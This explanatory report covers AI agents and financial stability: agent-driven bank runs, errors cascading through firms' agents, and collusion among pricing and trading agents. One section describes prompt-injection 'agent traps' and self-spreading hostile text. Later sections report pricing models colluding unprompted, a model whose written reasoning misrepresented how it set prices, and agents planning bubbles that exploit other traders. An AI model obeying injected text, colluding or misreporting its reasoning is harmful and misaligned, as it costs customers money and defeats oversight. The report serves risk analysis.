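Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and pays 1.5% on them, while the best rate elsewhere is 4%. If agents manage a fifth of the deposits and the bank can pay 4% on those alone, it pays an extra £50 million a year. If it has to pay 4% on all its deposits, the extra is £250 million. Savers gain what the bank loses, so this isn't in itself a loss to society, but the bank may charge borrowers more or take bigger risks to recover the money. It also becomes harder to fund thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages with deposits that agents move whenever a competitor pays more.

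This movement is gradual, and a bank can stop it by raising its rate. In a run, depositors fear losing their money, so an extra 1% of interest won't keep them, and suddenly offering it may make the bank look desperate. But a saver who lets an agent move deposits to earn an extra 25 basis points has also given it the access it would need to join a run.

American bankers disagree about whether AI will gradually draw deposits away from their banks. The heads of several large banks dismissed fears of mass movement in June 2026, according to CeFPro's *Bank Chiefs Dismiss AI Threat to Deposits* (2026). Bill Demchak of PNC argued that open banking, which lets customers give other companies access to their accounts, would matter more. But agents can use the same access, so his argument offers limited reassurance. A month later, Seay (2026) reported on an IntraFi survey of 402 senior bank executives,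 who saw the growing use of AI for financial advice as a threat to their relationships with depositors. Bank chiefs have an interest in calming investors, and IntraFi sells deposit services to banks.

### Barr's warning and Silicon Valley Bank

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in his speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* on 16 November 2026 that agents could detect differences in interest rates or signs of trouble and move funds at once, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). Such runs could move too fast for banks to manage their cash or for the authorities to step in on their usual timetable.

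Barr's speech describes a run caused by agents as a possibility, and there is no public record of one. Banks had, however, reported agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the banks couldn't verify the agents' authority. Barr called for stricter authentication, explicit consent and technical limits on what agents can do. Only the limits would do much about a run, because his warning also covered legitimate agents, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

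The economist Simon Johnson told a US House subcommittee that deposits could leave in "seconds, not minutes" once AI spots a weakness, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*. The experts in Crosman (2026), *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, thought that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made such a run unlikely any time soon. Inertia will probably make people slow to hand their accounts to agents, but it offers little protection against a run once they have done so.

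Bank runs can be very fast even without agents. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), about 24% of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank the next day, when about another $100 billion was due to leave, as Barr told Congress later that month. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bank's long-term bonds, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. People withdrew the money using phones and computers while worried messages spread among investors and on Twitter. Supervisors had too little time to respond, and agents might shorten such a run from a day to minutes.

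SVB's depositors were mostly companies. Rajan and Ruaño cite payments data showing that 22 banks had run-like outflows in March 2023, driven by a small number of large depositors. This suggests that agents managing company cash would be more dangerous than those managing household savings. A finance director with $50 million at one bank has a much stronger reason to withdraw early than a saver with £10,000. McKinsey reports that smaller companies already use software to move their cash between accounts automatically, though usually without AI agents.

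### How 10% in minutes compares with the rules

Suppose agents manage 20% of a bank's deposits and would withdraw half of that money in response to the same signal. When that signal occurs, 10% of the bank's deposits leave within minutes. Both the 20% and the half are assumptions, since nobody has measured either.

The Basel liquidity coverage ratio, an international rule, requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to cover its net outflow over 30 days of stress. The assumed outflow depends on the kind of deposit. Retail deposits count as "stable" if they are insured and the customer is unlikely to leave, for example because their salary goes into the account.

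| Case | Share of deposits that leaves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Basel assumption for stable retail deposits | 3–5% | 30 days |
| Basel assumption for less stable retail deposits | 10% or more | 30 days |
| Basel assumption for companies' uninsured deposits, other than those needed for day-to-day operations | 40% | 30 days |
| Illustrative run by agents | 10% | Minutes |
| SVB, 9 March 2023 | About 24% | One day |

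If a bank has £10 billion of retail deposits, 70% of them stable, the rule assumes that up to £650 million will leave over the month. In the illustrative run, £1 billion leaves by midday. A bank that held only the required minimum against these deposits would be £350 million short, though most banks hold more.

The speed of withdrawals matters at least as much as the amount. Banks hold much of their liquid assets in government bonds, which they have to sell or borrow against before they can use them to pay depositors. A bank could therefore have enough liquid assets for the month and still run out of cash in ten minutes. SVB was exempt from the ratio, but the comparison still shows that even the harshest assumption in the table allows a month for an outflow that could come in a day or two.

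The bank in the first example could cover a 10% outflow, since it holds cash equal to 15% of its deposits. The danger is that other depositors hear about the outflow and withdraw another 25%. If half of the agents shared a trigger, agents would have to control nearly half of all deposits to match SVB's one-day outflow on their own.

### Experiments with AI depositors

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven recent language models as depositors. In each trial, 15 agents based on the same model had money in one simulated bank and could withdraw it in any of 12 rounds. The bank would survive if enough of them left their money in. The agents couldn't communicate, and saw the bank's overall condition one round late. The bank failed in 27 of 35 trials. It failed every time with four of the models and never with the DeepSeek model.

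Fu and colleagues deliberately set the conditions close to the point where a run becomes likely, so the 77% isn't an estimate of the risk at a real bank. The method may also exaggerate withdrawals, because each agent reported a probability of leaving and the software then used that probability to decide at random whether it left. An agent that reports 5% in every round has a 46% chance of leaving within 12 rounds. But the random draws can't explain all the withdrawals, since the reported probabilities rose towards 53% as the bank weakened.

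Fu and colleagues then let agents promise to stay, with software enforcing the promise.

| Arrangement | Trials in which the bank failed |
|---|---|
| No promises | 27 of 35 |
| The bank pays depositors to stay | 16 of 35 |
| The bank asks depositors to stay without payment | 10 of 35 |
| Depositors form their own coalition | 9 of 35 |

Payment was the least effective remedy, partly because promised payments added to the bank's debts. All nine failures under coalitions came from the two GPT models, so a remedy that works for one model may do little for another. Early promises were associated with success across the paper's experiments, which makes sense because a promise not to withdraw is of little use once the money has gone. The nearest equivalent to such a promise at a real bank is a fixed-term account, though the bank has to pay more interest to persuade people to lock up their money.

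AI agents that share a model don't always make the same decision. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, studies withdrawals from an investment fund, which pose much the same problem as a bank run. Thirty of the fund's 50 investors can each withdraw 1 unit now or stay. In one of the cases the paper's formula covers, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do, so staying is better if fewer than 20 of them leave.

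In such cases, copies of the DeepSeek R1 model with identical instructions made different guesses about what the others would do, and only some left the fund. Simpler algorithms that learned by trial and error behaved much more like one another. When the fund could also default, these algorithms left too often even if it was in good shape, because a few bad experiences had made them too cautious. When Anand and colleagues gave each copy of R1 a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, the copies' expectations became more alike, and they left or stayed roughly as theory predicts. The R1 results come from one model that is now well behind the best, but they are a reason to test how often agents share a trigger before assuming that half of them do.

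Rajan and Ruaño used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to stand in for human depositors, so their simulation is weaker evidence about agents that manage money. In the simulation, which had three banks and was based on the events of 2023, the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) spread to First Republic, where 40% of depositors withdrew. Only 6% withdrew from a regional bank whose customers had few links to SVB's. Across the simulation, 81.3% of uninsured depositors and 34.5% of insured depositors withdrew.

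### Which remedies work at machine speed

Deposit insurance is the oldest answer to the problem that Diamond and Dybvig described. It covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank in the United States and £120,000 in Britain. Depositors who will be repaid even if their bank fails have little reason to run. Nobody has to act on the day, so insurance can work however fast the agents are. Its main gap is balances above the limit, as SVB's collapse showed.

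An agent also has to take deposit insurance into account. One told to "minimise the risk of loss" might move an insured £10,000 because of a rumour. Telling the model about the insurance may not be enough. The simulated depositors in Rajan and Ruaño's study knew whether they were insured, and a third of the insured ones still withdrew their money. A safer design would use ordinary software to check whether the balance is within the insurance limit and, if so, block any withdrawal prompted only by fears about the bank. The agent could still keep enough money elsewhere to pay bills if the bank failed and closed for a few days.

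Agents could even reduce the amount of money likely to be withdrawn in a run. A company with $2 million could have an agent spread it over eight banks so that all of it is insured, which would be tedious for a person. But as noted earlier, insured depositors needn't care how risky their bank is, and weak banks often pay the highest rates. Partly for this reason, American law restricts weak banks' use of deposits placed by brokers, though a bank may not know that an agent chose it.

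Transfer limits also work at machine speed, because software applies them. If agents could move no more than a tenth of each balance per day, the 10% outflow in the example would take ten days. Owners could still move the rest, but they would have to do it themselves. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the American broker Robinhood already keeps the money in its agent accounts separate, caps the amounts and provides a kill switch that stops an agent at once. One expert in the article urges banks to route all agents through a controlled "choke point", where a bank could slow them down without delaying other customers. Limits can be a problem for someone who needs a house deposit by Friday. They can also backfire, because an agent that can only withdraw money slowly has a reason to start sooner.

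Central banks can lend fast enough, but only if they and the borrowing bank have prepared. If the bank in the first example can borrow 80% of the value of its loans, it can pay out up to £87 million without selling any of them at a loss. To borrow within minutes, it must have already pledged the loans to the central bank, and the central bank must be able to lend at whatever hour the agents act. SVB had not prepared well enough to turn its assets into cash quickly. Central banks also try to lend only to solvent banks. Nobody can establish solvency in ten minutes, so the central bank needs to have examined the bank and valued its loans before a run begins.

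## Errors and attacks that pass between agents in business

When AI agents trade, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, so a mistake can pass through several firms even if every later agent works as its owner intended. According to *AgentBank* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, AI agents increasingly buy data, computing and one another's services with little human involvement.

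### How a wrong figure becomes a payment

Suppose a restaurant group needs 500 cases of olive oil, each with 12 bottles, for the next three months. Four agents handle the purchase.

1. The group's forecasting agent correctly estimates that the restaurants will use 6,000 bottles, but passes on the number without the unit.
2. The purchasing agent buys oil by the case, so it orders 6,000 cases at £60 each. The order comes to £360,000 instead of £30,000.
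3. The supplier's sales agent checks the group's credit and accepts the order. It then orders more oil from a bottler and books lorries.
4. The group's payment agent compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the contract, finds that all three agree, and pays.

The mistake becomes harder to correct at each step.

| Step | What the figure has become | What it takes to correct it |
|---|---|---|
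| Forecast | A number in a file | Someone at the group changes the number |
| Order | An offer to buy | The group can usually withdraw it until the supplier accepts |
| Contract | An obligation to pay | The supplier has to agree to cancel, and may charge for it |
| Payment | Money in the supplier's account | A card company can reverse some payments, but after an instant bank transfer the supplier usually has to return the money |

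*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) highlights the moment when an agent's output becomes a payment instruction, because the instruction changes people's rights and obligations. In the oil example, these change one step earlier, when the sales agent accepts the order.

None of the last three agents had a reason within its own task to question the figure. The purchasing agent's job was to buy what the forecast called for. The sales agent couldn't see how much oil the restaurants used, and a large order was good for the supplier. The payment agent would have caught an invoice that differed from the order, but every document repeated the same number. A warehouse manager would probably have asked where to store 72,000 bottles. People also make mistakes with units, but they usually take long enough over a purchase for someone like the warehouse manager to notice.

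A better model might not have helped, since the forecast and the purchasing agent's arithmetic were both right. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) similarly argues that in financial software built on language models, a fault in any component can spoil the result even when the model is strong.

Goals can also become distorted as agents delegate work to other agents, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact. For example, one agent might shorten "buy oil for the quarter if the price stays below £65" to "buy oil for the quarter", and the next agent would not receive the price limit.

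### How far one fault spreads

The restaurant group's agents each pass the figure to only one other agent. The supplier's sales agent passes its consequences to a bottler and a haulage firm, whose agents may place orders of their own. Whether a fault like this fades or grows depends mainly on one number:

spread number = recipients that each affected agent reaches × chance that each recipient accepts the bad input

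Epidemiologists use the same idea to work out whether a disease will spread. If the spread number is *R*, one faulty agent affects *R* others on average, they affect *R*², and so on. When *R* is below 1, the total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

which is the same sum as for the loop gain in financial markets.

| Recipients | Chance of acceptance | Spread number | Average number of agents affected, including the first | Chance that no recipient accepts the first bad message |
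|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 0.4 | 1.7 | 66% |
| 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 5 | 43% |
| 8 | 15% | 1.2 | Keeps growing | 27% |
| 12 | 10% | 1.2 | Keeps growing | 28% |

If each affected agent passes a fault to an average of 1.2 others, the fault will have affected an average of 32 agents after ten rounds and 225 after twenty, including the first. It stops spreading when there are no new agents for it to reach or when someone intervenes.

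The bottom row shows that more connections between agents are enough to make faults start spreading, even if the agents are no more careless. Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than the human networks they replace. They also warn of "phase transitions", in which a gradual change in a network suddenly alters how the whole network behaves. The spread number is a simple example, because little seems to happen as it rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but faults start spreading when it passes 1.

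A history of small faults is poor evidence that each affected agent passes a fault to fewer than one other agent on average. If each agent has 8 recipients and each recipient has a 15% chance of accepting the fault, the average is 1.2, but about 65% of faults still die out by luck, most of them early. A firm could easily see several faults die out and conclude that its network was safe.

The calculation also assumes that recipients accept or reject the input independently, which is doubtful if they run on similar models. Suppose each agent accepts 10% of bad inputs, but all agents accept the same 10%. The average spread number is still 0.8, but nine in ten faults do not spread at all, while one in ten has a spread number of 8 and reaches every connected agent. A low average is therefore reassuring only if the agents make different mistakes.

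### Hostile text that agents mistake for instructions

An attacker can cause the same kind of spread deliberately. In a prompt injection, an agent reads hostile text, for example on a web page or in an email, and treats it as instructions. This can happen because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. A purchasing agent might therefore act on a sentence that a supplier put on a product page to influence it.

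Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call such pages "agent traps" in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper on markets in which agents trade with one another. They expect these traps to become a growing route for financial scams as more agents gain the power to spend money. In the RUSI commentary *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2 December 2026), Arzu Abbasova warns that fraudsters no longer need to fool a person if they can fool the person's AI, which raises the question of who should bear the loss.

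Attackers can increase both parts of the spread number by testing many versions of a text until they find one that agents usually accept, and by writing it so that each agent passes it on. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Tiwari (2024) in which hostile text copied itself from agent to agent in this way. In another experiment, by Gu and colleagues (2024), a single altered image spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents as they exchanged ordinary messages. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, reaching a million takes about 20 steps, twice as many as reaching a thousand.

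Removing the original text may not end the attack. Hammond and colleagues also cite Ju and colleagues (2024), who altered one agent so that it treated false information as fact. The false information spread through group chats and persisted when agents saved what they had learned and looked it up later.

The model in Nagaraj and Lee's paper shows how an attack can make several things worse at the same time. In ordinary conditions, their simulated agents have a 0.4% chance of causing financial harm at each step, and 85% of the damage is recoverable. During an attack, the chance rises to 18%, only 25% is recoverable, and each harmful action reaches 2.5 times as far. Multiplied together, these changes increase the expected unrecovered loss per step by a factor of more than 500:

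(0.18 / 0.004) × (0.75 / 0.15) × 2.5 ≈ 560

Nagaraj and Lee chose these values for illustration, so the 560 isn't an estimate for any real firm. But the multiplication suggests that a firm could badly underestimate its risk by looking only at losses from ordinary mistakes.

### An experimental market for buyers' and sellers' agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how agents deal with one another in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses, which were Mexican restaurants or contractors. A restaurant customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one.

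Bansal and colleagues measured each customer's gain as

gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that bought the right dish at a restaurant without outdoor seating therefore cost its customer the whole price.

When the software gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. The leading models still did better than a simple rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but ignored requirements such as seating, so asking the other agents questions improved the results.

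More choice generally led to worse purchases. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

Agents also strongly preferred the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that answering first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller than that in at least one case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

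Preferring the first offer harms the customer when a better one arrives later, but not when the offers are equally good. It also gives businesses a reason to answer before checking anything. If the olive oil supplier's agent asked whether the restaurant group really wanted 6,000 cases, it might lose the next sale to a competitor that didn't ask.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents with fake awards and reviews, scare stories about competitors, and a weaker and a stronger prompt injection. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected, but prompt injections often diverted all the payments when the agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open-weight models.

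These differences make it hard to estimate a single chance of acceptance for a real market, where some agents will run on cheap or outdated models. A firm with a robust agent may still suffer if a supplier has a weak one. A false order from the supplier's compromised agent would contain no hostile text, so it would look like any other order.

The simulation has important limits. The businesses were invented, and the models are now well behind the best. Agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so a dishonest restaurant couldn't lose its reputation. In a real market, repeat customers would punish some of this behaviour, but they would have less effect on a fraudster who can open a new business every day.

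### How errors change along a chain

Hammond and colleagues measured what happens to facts when an AI repeatedly rewrites a text. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote the articles in different styles, such as humor or writing for teenagers, and tried to answer the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the answers that were still correct, which would be easy to miss if someone checked only one step.

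GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and asking for a funny version of a news story invites changes. An order with separate fields for product, quantity and unit wouldn't be distorted in the same way. The experiment is more relevant to the free text that agents exchange, such as market summaries, explanations and contract terms.

A later agent may correct an error, pass it on or make it worse, so it isn't enough to check the final answer. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) therefore measures false claims after every agent, and its measures include a recovery rate and an amplification factor. Its main experiment used 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, which produced 1,250 responses to evaluate. Further tests used chains of five and seven.

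*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) offers a mathematical way to combine such measurements. It represents an error as a list of numbers and its passage from one agent to the next as a matrix *W*, which can enlarge the error, shrink it or turn it into a different kind of error. If the longest path through the system has *L* hand-overs, the total effect depends on the sum

*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ

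The first term (*I*, the identity matrix) covers errors before any hand-over, the second covers those after one hand-over, and so on. This is the matrix version of the sum behind the spread number, except that it stops after *L* steps. A short chain can therefore make an error much larger but can't keep it going forever. If agents can send work back to one another, the path gets longer with every exchange.

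In the oil example, the purchasing agent could have averaged the forecast with the previous quarter's order of 500 cases. It would then have ordered 3,250 cases, and the hand-over would have multiplied the error by 0.5, cutting the excess from 5,500 cases to 2,750. The order would still have been far too large, but two or three such steps would have removed most of the error.

### Losses outside the laboratory

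All the results so far come from experiments, simulations or calculations in which no business lost money. One of the best-documented real losses from miscommunication between automated systems happened before businesses used language models. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital started using new trading software that its engineers had installed on only seven of eight servers. Orders for the new software carried a marker that an old program on the eighth server used for a different purpose. The marker activated the old program, which kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had gone through. Knight lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes.

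The cause resembles the missing unit in the oil example, because two pieces of software interpreted the same message differently. The case shows how expensive such a fault can be when nothing stops the resulting orders. It doesn't show how often AI agents misunderstand one another, and most of the direct loss fell on Knight rather than spreading along a chain of firms.

Report Fraud, the UK's national fraud reporting service, recorded a 370% increase in reports of AI-assisted fraud, according to RUSI. That category covers uses such as making a scam more convincing to a human victim, so the increase doesn't show how often fraudsters have tricked an agent into paying them.

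Human approval probably still stops many errors before they become payments. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 55% of AI uses in British finance involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England warned in November 2026 about the future use of agents in payments as well as trading.

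### Checks against outside records

The simplest remedy for the missing unit is ordinary software that rejects any order without one. To catch other errors, an agent has to compare what it receives with information that doesn't come from the previous agent. The purchasing agent could compare the forecast with last year's orders, the sales agent with the customer's past purchases, and the payment agent with the space in the warehouse.

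These records need to be independent, like backup systems. If each of the three later agents has a 50% chance of catching an error, the error gets past all three one time in eight when they use separate records, but half the time when they share one.

Better checks also reduce the spread number. If they halve the chance of acceptance from 15% to 7.5%, the number falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and a fault that could have kept growing reaches 2.5 agents on average.

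Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose one order in 1,000 is wrong, and a check catches 90% of wrong orders but flags 2% of correct ones. Among 100,000 orders, it will catch 90 errors and raise 1,998 false alarms, or about 22 for every error caught. Staff who handle these alarms may start approving everything. Strict checks therefore make sense for large or irreversible orders, and lighter ones for the rest.

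Tomašev and colleagues propose digital credentials that an agent can show to the agents it deals with. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that a seller has completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent could verify the signature. Credentials would help against the invented awards in the Microsoft experiment, as long as the buyer trusts whoever issued them. They wouldn't have helped with the olive oil, because the restaurant group's order was genuine and verifying a signature wouldn't have revealed the wrong number.

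Firms also need to repeat their tests when they change one part of a chain. A new model may write quantities in a different format, or stop querying unusual orders that the old one would have queried. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* recommends treating a new model, prompt or tool as a controlled change, and retesting it on known failures, high-risk cases and cases that worked before. However, a firm may not know when another company's agent has changed.

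### Spending caps and reversible payments

A spending cap limits the damage even if nobody recognises the error. With a cap of £50,000 per order, the restaurant group could still have bought its usual £30,000 of oil, but the £360,000 order would have failed. The group also needs a limit on total spending per day or per supplier, because a faulty agent could stay under the cap by placing eight orders of £45,000.

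The seller can help enforce the limit on an agent's orders. Google's AP2 payment protocol lets an agent show a seller a signed mandate from its user. If the mandate includes the limit, the seller's agent can reject an order that exceeds it, even if the buyer's software has failed.

Capping what each agent can do protects its buyer but doesn't necessarily protect the market. In the savings example, £2 billion left the bank even though every agent stayed within its cap.

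A separate wallet for each agent also caps the agent's spending at what its owner has put in, but it leaves a lot of money idle. *AgentBank* proposes replacing separate wallets with a shared reserve, which it estimates would cut idle money by 52–77%. But the reserve may run out if many agents need to pay at once, so a payment system that protects agents from one another has to give up some of that saving.

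Reversible payments give people time to find a mistake. The restaurant group could tell its payment agent to hold any payment above £100,000 for a day, during which warehouse staff might query the delivery of 6,000 cases. The supplier would have to wait for its money, and dishonest buyers could abuse a right to reverse payments after receiving the goods. One solution is for a third party to hold the money until the buyer confirms delivery. The third party would charge a fee, which may be reasonable for £360,000 of oil but not for data that costs a few pence.

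Human reviewers can release or cancel the held payments, but they may be overwhelmed when many agents go wrong together. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine but can examine only a limited number. Suppose they have time for 20 payments a day. If 10 harmful payments arrive, they stop 9. If 400 arrive, they stop 18, and 382 go through. Held payments therefore shouldn't go through automatically if nobody has reviewed them in time. Keeping them on hold will delay some urgent payments, so firms need another way to make those.

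### Separated markets

Tomašev and colleagues would also put barriers between markets in which agents trade with one another and the rest of the economy. They call such a market a "sandbox economy", and describe it as permeable if events inside it can affect the economy outside. They expect a large and highly permeable one to emerge by default, because people will connect their agents to existing shops, banks and suppliers.

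One possible barrier is a special currency for agents. For example, agents might trade computing time and data in tokens, but be able to exchange only £1 million of tokens a day for pounds. If a fault made token prices collapse, people who owned tokens would still lose money, but the daily limit would restrict how many tokens agents could sell for pounds.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless, so the barrier has to let something through. An agent needs to spend real money to buy olive oil, for example. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single participant controls how permeable the market is. A firm that restricts its own agents may lose business to one that doesn't, while most of the benefit of its caution goes to others. Separation is therefore more practical for trade in digital services or for regulator-run trials than for everyday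 purchases.

Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight within these markets. Automated overseers would watch transactions and enforce basic rules. A second automated system would temporarily freeze suspicious accounts or payments and collect evidence. People would decide the most complex, unusual or costly cases. The proposal would allow a response at machine speed, but they haven't tested it. An overseer that runs on the same model as the agents might accept the same bad inputs, and one that mistakenly freezes a payment agent that is working properly could leave its owner's bills unpaid.

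Hammond and colleagues suggest concentrating on the agents with the most connections. If one marketplace's sales agent deals with 10,000 buyers while most agents deal with eight, a small improvement to that agent may prevent more harm than the same improvement to hundreds of others. They also recommend using a variety of models and updating them gradually, as discussed earlier.

Stopping the spread doesn't undo actions already taken. If the restaurant group corrects its forecast on Tuesday, Monday's order, the supplier's contract with the bottler and the lorry bookings still exist. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, lists completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes among the tasks of recovery. To do this, firms need a record of which actions followed from which message. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to keep tamper-proof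 logs in a common format, which would let the group and its supplier trace each order back to the number 6,000 and work out which to cancel first.

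## Agents that collude with or exploit one another

The restaurant group had good reason to look for the mistake in its olive oil order, because it cost the group money. A firm has much less reason to investigate an agent that earns more than expected, even though the agent may have learned to keep prices high alongside its competitors or to exploit other traders' predictable habits.

### How two sellers settle on a high price

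In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating, because each responds to what the others charge. Suppose two online shops sell the same phone charger, which costs each shop £6. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop has an agent that sets its price every morning after seeing the other shop's price from the day before.

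If both shops charge £10, each earns £200 a day. If one cuts its price to £9, it gets all the customers and earns £300 that day. The next morning the other shop's agent matches the cut, and from then on each shop earns £150 a day. The first shop therefore gains £100 once and loses £50 every day after that.

Let *δ* be the value today of £1 earned tomorrow. Keeping the price at £10 is worth 200 / (1 − *δ*), while cutting it is worth 300 + 150*δ* / (1 − *δ*). Keeping the high price is better if *δ* is above two-thirds, as it is for any shop that cares about next week's profits.

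The agents can reach this result without anyone programming the calculation. In Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error, an agent keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every action in every situation. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that the agent sometimes takes the action with the best estimate and sometimes tries another, less often as time goes on. After each action, it updates the table:

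new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation)

where *α* is the weight on the latest experience. An agent that leaves its price at £10 while the other shop charges £9 sells nothing, so it soon learns to match the cut. Once both agents do this, the estimates change too. With *δ* at 0.95, the table will value staying at £10 at about £4,000 and cutting to £9 at about £3,150. If *δ* were zero, the agent would compare only £200 with £300 and cut its price every time.

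The idea that algorithms could collude emerged around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), but it became a major topic with a study by Calvano and colleagues (2020). In that study, Q-learning agents competing in a simulated market learned to charge more than competitive prices. Two agents made about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, and four made about 56%. When the researchers forced one of two agents to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and prices then gradually climbed back.

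### Language models as sellers

Unlike Q-learning agents, which start with an empty table and need hundreds of thousands of rounds to fill it, language models have already been trained on text about price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues, who were apparently the first to test whether pricing agents built on language models would collude without being told to. The agents quickly reached high prices, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

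A shop may not detect collusion by reading the reasoning that its pricing model writes before setting a price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the written reasoning and pricing behaviour of nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model's reasoning accurately described its intention to cooperate but misrepresented how it arrived at its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour also kept prices above the competitive level. Accurate reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee competitive prices, and a shop that reads "avoid a price war" in the log may see nothing wrong with it.

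Sellers can also avoid competition by selling different things. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several goods and remembered earlier rounds. The firms divided the market without sending each other messages. This would be hard to spot from prices alone, because each customer would find only one firm selling what they wanted.

The same paper cites Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a marketplace and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit a buyer's agent. In the Microsoft experiment described earlier, buyers' agents usually accepted the first offer. A marketplace could learn that it earns more from such agents by first showing the sellers who pay the highest commissions, and those sellers could learn that they can raise their prices and still make the sale, without either side needing to know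 what the other was doing.

### Traders that hold back

Informed traders in financial markets can collude by trading less, although these markets seem less suited to collusion because traders don't post a price and wait for customers. Suppose two traders learn that a share trading at £100 is worth £110. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by £1, and both pay the final price.

| What the traders do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit |
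|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | £106.67 | £11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | £105.00 | £12,500 each |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 2,500 and 3,750 | £106.25 | £9,375 and £14,063 |

Both agents do better by holding back, but either could make an extra £1,563 by being the only one to stop. Suppose they have learned to return to full competition for a few rounds whenever the price goes above £106. Each of those rounds costs £1,389, so two are enough to outweigh the gain. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

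Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that Q-learning agents could learn collusive trading strategies without agreement, communication or intent. They simulated a market with informed speculators, a market maker who set prices, noise traders who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and long-term investors who paid little attention to news. When Q-learning agents replaced the speculators, they earned higher profits than competing traders would have.

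Price triggers worked only when there was little noise. If other people's orders often move the share by £2, agents can't tell from a price of £106.25 whether one of them has stopped colluding. At moderate levels of noise, the extra profits disappeared. At high levels they came back for a different reason, which Goldstein and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". An agent that buys heavily on an unlucky day lowers the value of that action in its table and may never try it again. If an action does well by luck, the agent tries it more often, which corrects the estimate. Returns on large trades vary more, so bad luck is more likely to put the agent off them. The simple algorithms in the fund experiment described earlier became too cautious in much the same way.

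In the example, holding back leaves the share at £105 instead of £106.67, so anyone who uses the price to judge the company learns less. Dou and colleagues found that collusion also made shares harder to trade. According to Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, similar algorithms, concentrated AI technology and exclusive data all make collusion easier, but agents can collude without being alike. Requiring traders to use different models would therefore only partly help.

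### Speculators that plan a bubble

The agents in that study could only react to what had already happened. In October, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) covered a second working paper by the same researchers. This paper gives the agents a planning module so they can anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market.

Suppose good news raises the value of a share from £100 to £110. The planning agents buy together until the price reaches £112. Investors who follow trends then buy because the price is rising, which pushes it to £120. The agents sell to them at around £118, and the price falls back to £110. The trend followers have paid about £8 too much per share.

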